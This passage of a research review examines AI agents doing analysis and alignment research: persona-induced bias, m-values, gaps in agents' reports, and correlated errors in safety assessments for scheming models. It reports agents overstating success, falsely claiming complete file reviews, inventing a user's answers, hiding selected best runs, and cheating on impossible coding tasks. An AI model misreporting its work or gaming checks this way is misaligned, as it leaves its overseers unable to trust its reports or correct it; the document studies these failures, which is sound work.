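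Bertran and colleagues also tested how much a written specification leaves open by giving agents one human team's documented soccer analysis and letting them deviate where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the documentation left open did not change the conclusion. However, the test covered only one team's analysis of one dataset.

### Opposing beliefs and opposing results

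Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a belief without telling them to confirm it. In their main experiment, some agents favoured tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare, while others held the opposite views. The researchers told both groups to analyse the same survey data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Each group had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

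The agents estimated how support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Anti-immigration agents tended to report a fall and pro-immigration agents a rise, with an average gap of 0.020, or two percentage points of support. The gap among 42 human teams with a known stance was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large (before rounding). Opposing personas also produced different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

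Some of the gap did not depend on any real relationship in the data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, a gap of 0.008 remained. The gap also did not come mainly from obvious mistakes. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they examined.

In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as agents saw what they had found and decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent picked its main finding. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent described the negative results as consistent, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That is a standard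 precaution, but the agent had more reason to think of it because the result was unwelcome.

The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Holding other choices constant, using the stock of foreign-born residents cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using the flow of new migrants raised them about fivefold. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to use flows. The stock better fits the task, which was to estimate the effect of a larger immigrant share. But the instructions also listed flow measures and told agents to try alternatives, so choosing flows was a way of resolving an ambiguity in the task.

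### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

A multiverse is the set of results obtained by running every defensible combination of choices. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, to show how unusual a reported result is within that set. It is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. In symbols,

m(t₀) = 2 · min{ Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀] },

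where t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones, and T(A) is its result. Doubling the smaller probability allows for extreme results in either direction. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks what would happen with new data, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and asks what would happen with another analysis.

Agentic Bootstrap estimates the m-value in four steps:

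1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every model they fit, including those they discard.
3. A reviewer model removes analyses with serious methodological errors.
4. A program counts how many of the remaining results are at least as high as the reported one and how many are at least as low, then doubles the smaller share.

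The same method could apply to comparing a linear probe with asking a model directly. Suppose agents log 1,000 defensible versions of that experiment, and a paper reports that the probe leads by 8 points. If 18 versions show a lead of at least 8 points, m = 2 × 18/1,000 = 0.036. If the versions were independent, the standard error of m would be about 0.008. But versions from the same agent resemble each other, so Miao and colleagues calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

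For the immigration question, they built a reference set of 4,392 analyses from 60 runs, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of these estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval of a single analysis spanned 0.014. The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

Miao and colleagues placed 897 analyses by the human teams within this set. If these had been random draws from it, 5% would have had m below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. One human estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, which looks overwhelming by the usual test, but its m-value was 0.03. Miao and colleagues see the excess of extreme results as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

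### Which analyses count as plausible

The m-value depends on how often each option appears in the reference set. In the probe example, suppose 900 versions train on facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions, and 100 train on lies told under pressure. Nine versions in each group reach a lead of 8 points. If the agents had split evenly between the two kinds of training data, the same success rates would give 5 + 45 = 50 such versions, and m would be 0.10. The same reported result would then no longer look unusual.

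Agentic Bootstrap thus treats an option as more plausible if agents try it more often. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated set of analyses. When they rebuilt the set with Codex, the human results kept nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.93). This shows that the two agents try similar analyses. People may try a wider range, since about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried.

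A narrow reference set can make honest analyses look extreme. If human and agent results both followed normal distributions with the same mean, and the human standard deviation were 31% larger, 13.5% of human results would fall outside the agents' middle 95% even without selective reporting. The real distributions are not normal, but an excess over the expected 5% can't by itself show that researchers selected their results. The personas have the opposite effect because they push agents towards extreme results, which widens the reference set.

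The reference set also leaves out choices that nobody thought to vary. Miao and colleagues told agents to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables, but a fixed list can miss a lot. Balaji and colleagues point out that when Bertran and colleagues sorted the choices in their soccer runs into predefined categories, a third of the 1,120 items did not fit.

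Reviewers decide which analyses stay in the set, and they disagree. The human reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study passed 69% of analyses on average but agreed only weakly on which ones. Gao and Xiao tried a different approach on ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, and another rated them against written criteria before anyone saw an estimate. The second agent rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers, it rejected a choice behind the main result. Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to exclude inconvenient results, but it doesn't settle whether the authors or the agent were right.

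*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. The m-value shows only whether a result is typical. If most agents make the same mistake and one analyst avoids it, the correct result may have the lowest m-value.

### Consistent estimates and changeable verdicts

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also studied the immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 independent runs. The paper separates the design layer, meaning the choices that produce the estimates, from the verdict layer, where the agent draws a conclusion from them.

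The designs varied widely. Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models and Codex fitted 359, while a sample of 20 human teams fitted 342. None of the agents' models matched a human model on all 174 recorded choices. Claude Code usually included both the stock and the flow of immigrants in its main model, which none of the sampled human teams did. Yet about 77% of Claude Code's estimates and 61% of Codex's were not significantly different from zero. Few runs found support for the hypothesis, and only 8 of 72 human teams had found support.

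Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with two other prompts. In one, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code: significant negative estimates | Claude Code: runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex: significant negative estimates | Codex: runs supporting the hypothesis |
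|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated belief | 18.7% | 2 of 20 | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had little effect. The instruction to select supporting results reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts but changed its estimates only slightly, and it barely affected Codex. Claude Code was doing what it had been told, so it was neither filling a gap in its instructions nor departing from them. But a reader would need to know about the instruction to interpret the verdict.

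The agents did fill a gap by deciding how many estimates had to be negative and significant to count as support. Some wrote a rule in advance, such as requiring this for at least four of six outcomes. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked a rule. With the selective instruction, only 8 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained one, down from 11. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

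Their own counts suggest that a written rule offered little protection. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the eleven in the default condition. Alizadeh and colleagues describe three runs in which Claude Code loosened its criteria, so a rule helps only if the agent follows it.

An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, estimates how far the choices explain the results. Fifteen choices explained 1% of the variation in estimates within Claude Code's runs, 22% within Codex's and 2% within human teams. Four of these choices explained 60% of the variation in conclusions for Claude Code, 26% for Codex and 12% for human teams. The 60% may be too high because it rests on 20 runs, whereas the human figure uses 71 teams. The draft shows this problem in the human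 data, where choices explained 20% of the differences between teams' estimates, but about 81% when the analysis used only 20 teams.

### Reconciling wide spread with stable conclusions

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from measuring different things. Alizadeh and colleagues look at all the estimates in a run and the verdict based on them, while Miao and colleagues compare the single findings that agents chose to report. In Codex's default runs, 23.4% of estimates were significantly negative and 15.8% significantly positive. An agent that weighs all of them may consistently conclude that the evidence is weak, but one that must report a single estimate can choose a significant one in either direction.

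Findings on the effect of a stated belief are harder to reconcile. Miao and colleagues found a gap even before agents chose their main finding. They found a similar gap when they switched to Codex and when they fixed the quantity to estimate. The prompts may explain the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief in one sentence. Miao and colleagues also used the personas to tell agents to approach the analysis from that perspective and trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and they began the instructions for every round with a reminder to "recall your perspective".

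Ten rounds also gave agents more chances to react to unwelcome results. The first-round results were nearly identical, which fits Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that a belief alone has little effect. But the two studies also used different models, and neither varied the reminders or the number of rounds separately.

Gao and Xiao's 150 Claude agents disagreed on all six questions about trading in a large US stock fund, even though none had been given a persona. On whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation. The meaning of the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, was clear, and the middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points a year.

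Personas therefore probably exaggerate how consistently an unprompted agent would lean one way, but not how much a group of agents would disagree. Real users are not always neutral. Bertran and colleagues liken a user who describes a hypothesis as plausible to their mildly positive persona, and a user who asks for supporting evidence to their confirmation-seeking persona. A request to "show that" a probe beats a baseline is closer to the confirmation-seeking persona.

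In Gao and Xiao's study, letting agents learn from one another did not settle which choice was right. Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. After agents saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

The amount of disagreement also depended on the model. Among 35 Codex agents given the same questions, 34 counted shares, and the middle half of their volume estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. A researcher who used only Codex would see little disagreement, even though the question left the choice of measure open.

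## What agents' final reports leave out

Gao and Xiao could compare 150 analyses, but a researcher who delegates one experiment usually gets one report. The researcher has to search the code or the log for anything the report leaves out.

A report can mislead by omission, overstatement or false statement. Suppose an agent trains a linear probe with ten seeds, tests it only on lies a model tells while playing a role, and keeps the best score. Reporting that score without mentioning the other nine seeds is an omission. Concluding that the probe "detects deception" is an overstatement, because the agent tested only one kind of lie. Describing the score as the mean of ten seeds is a false statement, as the log would show.

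An agent that resolves an open choice without reporting it has omitted something. If it departs from its instructions without disclosing this, the report can contain either an omission or a false statement, depending on the wording. For example, an agent that replaced the specified linear probe with a small neural network omits the change if it writes "the probe", but makes a false statement if it writes "the linear probe".

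### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logs. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to have their work recorded. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. For each session with both a report and a log, they calculated

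omission = 1 − (actions that a claim in the report refers to) / (all actions in the log).

The mean was 0.906, so the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. This measure counts every unmentioned action, including those the reader didn't need to know about.

The second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. Its score was

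F1 = 2m / (r + l),

where r is the number of actions in the model's list, l the number in the log, and m the number that match by type. The mean was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log.

The omission and recoverability scores mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so a session with those numbers would score at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93 on omission, however good its report. The actual median was 0.949. A reader who correctly inferred four of the 59 actions and no others would score 8/63 = 0.13 on recoverability, and the actual median was 0.143.

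Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few readers need to know every file an agent opened to find a bug. Coverage is also a poor measure of the quality of the work. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The study also found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This would be worrying in research, where readers most need an accurate account when the agent has changed course. But part of the correlation follows from how the measures are defined. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more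 closely than the log.

### Questions a report cannot answer

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring what a reader needs. They questioned copies of agents partway through coding tasks and put the same 4,799 questions to a model that had not done the work. That model scored 92.7% with the full execution record, 73.6% with everything displayed in the terminal, and 52.0% with only the agents' reports. At the end of 30 tasks with a working fix, it still scored 91.9% from the record but 57.1% from the reports, even though the user had just asked the agent to assess the remaining risks.

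Because the questions came from the execution record, some concern details that a supervisor doesn't need. Two language models therefore judged whether each question in a sample was relevant to supervision. On the 125 questions that both judged relevant, answers based on the record scored 91.4% and answers based on the reports scored 55.3%.

Two of the cases show why relevance matters. While working on the web framework Django, an agent found that on some sites, users who changed their password could get a server error when they next visited from another device. Its reports never described this risk, which left the developer unaware of a possible fault. In a task on the testing tool pytest, an agent temporarily reverted its own changes to run a comparison, and the comparison crashed. It restored the changes, ran the comparison successfully and reported only the final result. This omission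 probably did no harm.

One human annotator estimated that 55% of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned without enough detail to answer the question, and another estimated 59%. Adding another brief mention didn't help. Adding evidence raised scores by 11 to 28 points over a mention alone, depending on which model read the report, though that evidence had been chosen with knowledge of the correct answers. The deception probe that Cooney and colleagues re-examined had the same problem, since "calibrated to 1%" mentions the threshold but could describe two different procedures.

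Xu and colleagues also tested whether the missing facts would affect supervision. A model acting as supervisor read the reports and wrote the agent's next instruction. It then wrote the instruction again after being given either a fact missing from the reports or one it could already have learned from them. Adding the missing fact changed the instruction 72% of the time and adding the known fact 53%, a difference of 18.9 percentage points in the paired analysis. Since even a known fact changed more than half of the instructions, many of the changes probably had little to do with the new information. In a manual check, only one of seven instructions explicitly addressed the missing fact. When agents continued the work, those with the better-informed instructions did better in four of 14 comparisons and worse in none. Missing facts may well change what a supervisor does, but this evidence is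 weak, and no human supervisors took part.

### Claims that go further than the work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied claims that coding agents make about their work but that their records contradict or fail to support. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one such claim in 37% of them and three or more in 13%.

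To find out what kinds of claim these were, they collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error. They classified 339 claims, some in more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed the changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the directory contained ten |
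| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | one audio component blamed for silence, without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | new software "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the old version |

Agents often overstate success on the basis of work they really did. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging on startup. It tested the plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but when the user tried it, it hung again. The test hadn't involved the services that the plugin would use in practice.

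These shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can easily notice a plugin that hangs but may not challenge an incorrect explanation, so the true mix of errors could be quite different. The 37% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from a separate sample that the researchers checked themselves.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research lab Transluce, uses a broader measure. It counts an agent as overselling when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is "materially better, more complete, or more verified" than the evidence supports, and the agent had an accurate account available to it. The definition covers claiming certainty without checking, leaving errors out of a report of success, and claiming work that never happened.

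A model judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Transluce does not explain the sixfold difference in the overall rates, which could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, so the higher rate is weak evidence about the latest models.

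The 34.7% is close to Yang and colleagues' 37%, but Transluce counts a session if the agent oversells at any point, even if it later corrects itself, while Yang and colleagues count individual reports. Both studies draw on SWE-chat, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do, so their similar figures are weak evidence about agents used elsewhere. Transluce acknowledges that omissions are harder to detect than false claims, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that didn't happen.

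In one of Transluce's severe cases, an agent planning a project tried to ask the user sixteen questions, but the question tool was broken and returned empty answers. The agent invented an answer each time, attributed it to the user, and saved the results in a file of decisions that later agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from. The file documented the choices, but anyone reading it would have believed that the user had made them.

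### Admitting a gap, hiding it or denying it

A controlled test can separate omissions from false statements more clearly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection. The files fit in each model's context window, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

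Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the runs with unread files, the agent falsely claimed a full review in 52.8%, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. These rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour.

Counting omissions as well as false claims changes how the models compare. Among incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% and Grok-4.6 in only 10%. But Grok left the gap unmentioned in another 66%, while Claude never did, so the totals for misleading reports are 59% for Claude and 76% for Grok. A measure that counts only false claims would make Grok look far more honest than Claude. Yang and colleagues warn that training that rewards only the absence of false claims would favour omission.

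Agents that admitted their review was incomplete did the worst reviews, but their users knew that more checking was needed. Each collection contained planted defects, and these agents missed 77% of them, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review and 32% for agents that had opened every file.

### From software to experiments

These studies mostly cover software work, where users can often test a claim by running the program. Running a flawed experiment often doesn't reveal the flaw, so users are less likely to catch a misleading report. The rates from software work also don't measure how often research agents write misleading reports.

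Some omissions also matter more in research than in ordinary coding. If an agent fixes a bug on its tenth attempt, the earlier failures don't change whether the fix works. But if it runs a probe with ten seeds and reports only one, the missing results change how the reported score should be interpreted.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that research agents had written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. As in many of the software cases, the agents had usually done some real work and then described it wrongly.

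Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe an earlier case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' reports mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although the transcripts show that the agents knew about it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

An omission and an overstatement can also occur in the same sentence. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5 mini studied whether removing half of a small neural network's connections would save energy. Its code calculated 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal, which meant no saving. The report gave about 596 picojoules, half the calculated figure, "assuming" that the hardware would skip the missing connections. It stated this assumption but left out the calculated result.

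In one researcher's anecdotal account, Claude Opus 4.6 ran interpretability experiments for about 36 hours, mostly unattended, and kept a research log. When the researcher came to write up the results, some of the scripts only loosely matched their descriptions in the log, and Claude had skipped obvious follow-up experiments without saying so. Most of the work they checked had no obvious mistakes, but the mismatches were frequent enough that the researcher didn't trust the rest. They also doubted that they knew the subject well enough to catch every error, which is likely to be a common problem when people delegate research outside their own field.

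## Hidden choices in an overall safety assessment

A researcher who distrusts one report can check the code or repeat the experiment. But a decision to release a new model depends on many reports, which someone has to combine into a single judgement. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call this judgement an overall safety assessment, and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that such an assessment could be disastrously wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

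The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can safely test an advanced model by giving it real chances to cause serious harm, so researchers must judge it from proxies such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what these proxies show, and combining them, are tasks without clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on that judgement make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
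4. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same errors, and their studies share methods and assumptions.
5. An assessment that treats those studies as independent is too confident, even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Few people dispute the need for proxies. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls its evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and adds that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. The other premises are more contested.

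### Judgement calls in clear-cut tasks

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, whose results experts can check, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. In the early stages of automation, agents would do mostly crisp work, such as running experiments, while people decided what the results meant. But Bowkis and colleagues note that these apparently crisp tasks "contain many judgement calls about details". In automated red teaming, where an agent tries to make a model misbehave, the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a transcript and how to present the results.

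These underspecified choices affect the assessment through the people who write it. A person who reads that a model misbehaved in none of 500 trials has to decide how much weight to give that result, perhaps without knowing what the agent would have counted as misbehaviour. The choice can be as small as a file name. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Few specifications would cover file names, and an agent with this habit might repeat it in every evaluation it writes.

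A real case from a capability benchmark shows how much a default can matter. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The grading code ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished without triggering it. The code graded only 51% of that agent's conversations, and the software stored the rest as failures by default. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

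That default made the agent look less capable, but a safety test that stored ungraded conversations as "no violation found" would make a model look safer. Every other evaluation built on the same software would have the same bias.

People wrote the leaderboard's code, so the case also supports the common reply that human research has unreported choices too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this reply to their argument, and claim only that agents' errors will be harder to find. Liu found the leaderboard's errors because its logs were public, and the maintainers confirmed them within five weeks.

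### Whether people can supervise the work

Researchers can avoid fuzzy judgement by automating research only on problems with a measurable outcome. Wen and colleagues conclude from their weak-to-strong experiment that research on such problems "is already practical". They expect that the main difficulty will become designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Anthropic says that it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems "aren't nearly as neat". It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work.

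This is a good reason to start with measurable problems, but people still have to decide whether the measure captures what they care about. The experiment shows how hard this is, since none of its authors predicted how the agents would exploit the score. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow once agents also propose the metrics, because a flaw in a metric would affect all later work that optimises it.

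The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about experiments in general. In a 2025 essay, he argues that most empirical alignment work resembles normal science, such as biology or physics, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies also have a strong incentive to get better at evaluating AI research, because difficulty evaluating it slows down their other projects. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. He concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. His view of the overall assessment is therefore close to that of Bowkis and colleagues.

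There is disagreement over the experiments that feed into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that much of science's success comes from later work correcting earlier mistakes. Physicists believed in a light-carrying ether for decades before experiments and a new theory displaced it. An alignment error might be discovered only after a dangerous model is released, so the first judgement has to be right.

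A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that experiments often don't measure what their authors think. The commenter had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, because the conflict came from an unstated assumption about what one of the experiments measured. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment can test it. The commenter answered that people can check a reviewer's claim that something is missing, but can't check a claim that nothing is missing.

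Silent choices fit the commenter's description. If a report omits a choice, nothing prompts the reader to test it. Repeating the work may not help either. In Arcadia's reruns, the agents made the same decisions again.

The evidence that errors go undetected is weaker than the evidence that agents make them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Researchers caught all of these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They predict that errors will become harder to catch because training on human approval removes only the errors people notice, and because agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper contains no measurement of either effect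 in alignment research.

### Ten evaluations with one shared default

Suppose that each of ten evaluations has a 0.2 probability of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten do so is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that agents built all ten on the same software, and that there is a 5% chance that one of its defaults spoils every evaluation. The probability that all ten wrongly clear the model becomes

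γ + (1 − γ)·q¹⁰,

where γ = 0.05 is the probability of the shared failure and q is the probability that an evaluation fails for its own reasons. If q is 0.158, each evaluation still fails 20% of the time overall, so its individual error rate hasn't changed. But the chance that all ten fail together is now about 5%, roughly 500,000 times the independent figure.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same formula to AI auditors. The formula comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup systems that fail from a common cause. Adding more evaluations with the same default shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below γ. Two independent evaluations would both fail only 4% of the time, less often than ten evaluations with the shared default would all fail.

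The assessment changes accordingly. Suppose researchers begin with a 10% probability that the model is scheming, and the evaluations always clear a model that isn't. After ten clear results, Bayes' rule gives

0.1·J / (0.1·J + 0.9),

where J is the probability that all ten wrongly clear a scheming model. Under independence, the remaining risk is about one in 88 million. With the shared default, it is about one in 180.

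The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated the real figure. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because even a 0.1% chance of a shared failure would be about 10,000 times the figure for independent failures.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers find no scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. They also warn that correlations can change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible could fail at once.

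Assuming that claims are independent when they are correlated can also make an assessment too cautious. Evaluations act as backups for one another, so ignoring their correlation leads to overconfidence, but some safety cases require every claim to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of an emergency plan that relies on the same team and budget to monitor incidents and to take a model offline. If a case needs ten claims that are each 95% likely, it holds with probability 0.60 if the claims are independent and 0.95 if they are either all true or all false.

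### How often models fail together

Researchers have good evidence that language models share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

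k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. In the example of ten evaluations, the correlation between any two is only 0.21, so a small chance of a shared failure can do great damage without a high correlation.

Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. This supports the claim that AI errors are more correlated than human ones, but the comparison favours people because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make would count as the right answer. Human errors are correlated too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict.

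Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

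p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

When one type of linear probe read the models' verdicts, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. Pairs differed much more in their error rates, so choosing accurate models may matter more than choosing models from different developers.

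Agreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose each judge's score is the true score plus a shared error c and an individual error. Averaging many judges' scores removes the individual errors but leaves c, and subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels c. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that finding such an error takes outside information or further assumptions.

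Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently. A link appeared when every question in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A shared default that few people would think to report can therefore create correlated errors by itself.

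Models' forecasting errors can correlate strongly even when their forecasts are independent, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happen, two forecasters who guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, will have errors that correlate at 0.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors on 568 questions. This result seems relevant to an overall safety assessment, which is also a probability, but it is easy to overread as evidence that the models' forecasts are similar.

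None of these studies measured errors in alignment research. Agents doing alignment research do converge, as Anthropic's did on sycophancy, but they can choose the same method without sharing a mistake. The claim that agents' alignment studies share more errors than human ones is a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody has tested it.

### Discounting the evidence and questioning the frame

Some readers of Bowkis and colleagues' paper expect a different outcome. One argued online that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight, so the main problem will be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

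This works only if people discount the evidence as a whole. Suppose they instead discount each of the ten evaluations separately, raising their estimate of its chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model from 20% to 50%. If they still treat the errors as independent, they will put the chance that all ten fail at 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, which is a fiftieth of the 5% in the example.

Another reader objected that the framing itself may be wrong, because better ways to combine a fixed set of evaluations won't help if the set leaves out the right question. Before 2008, analysts priced packages of loans with models whose correlations came from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was sound on its own terms, but together they failed when prices fell. In aviation, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required, and it took outside researchers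 to show that pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

The analogies show that such failures happen but don't show how likely they are in alignment. They also expose a limit of the worked example, which assumes that someone can identify the shared failure and quantify it. Bowkis and colleagues list shared conceptual frameworks as a source of correlation and say that some correlations will be unknown.

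### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues think agents must learn to do fuzzy research tasks reliably, and they consider two ways to train them. One is to train on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task. And if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure.

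The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. For example, two agents might debate a result so that a person has to settle only one disputed point. Some of these smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

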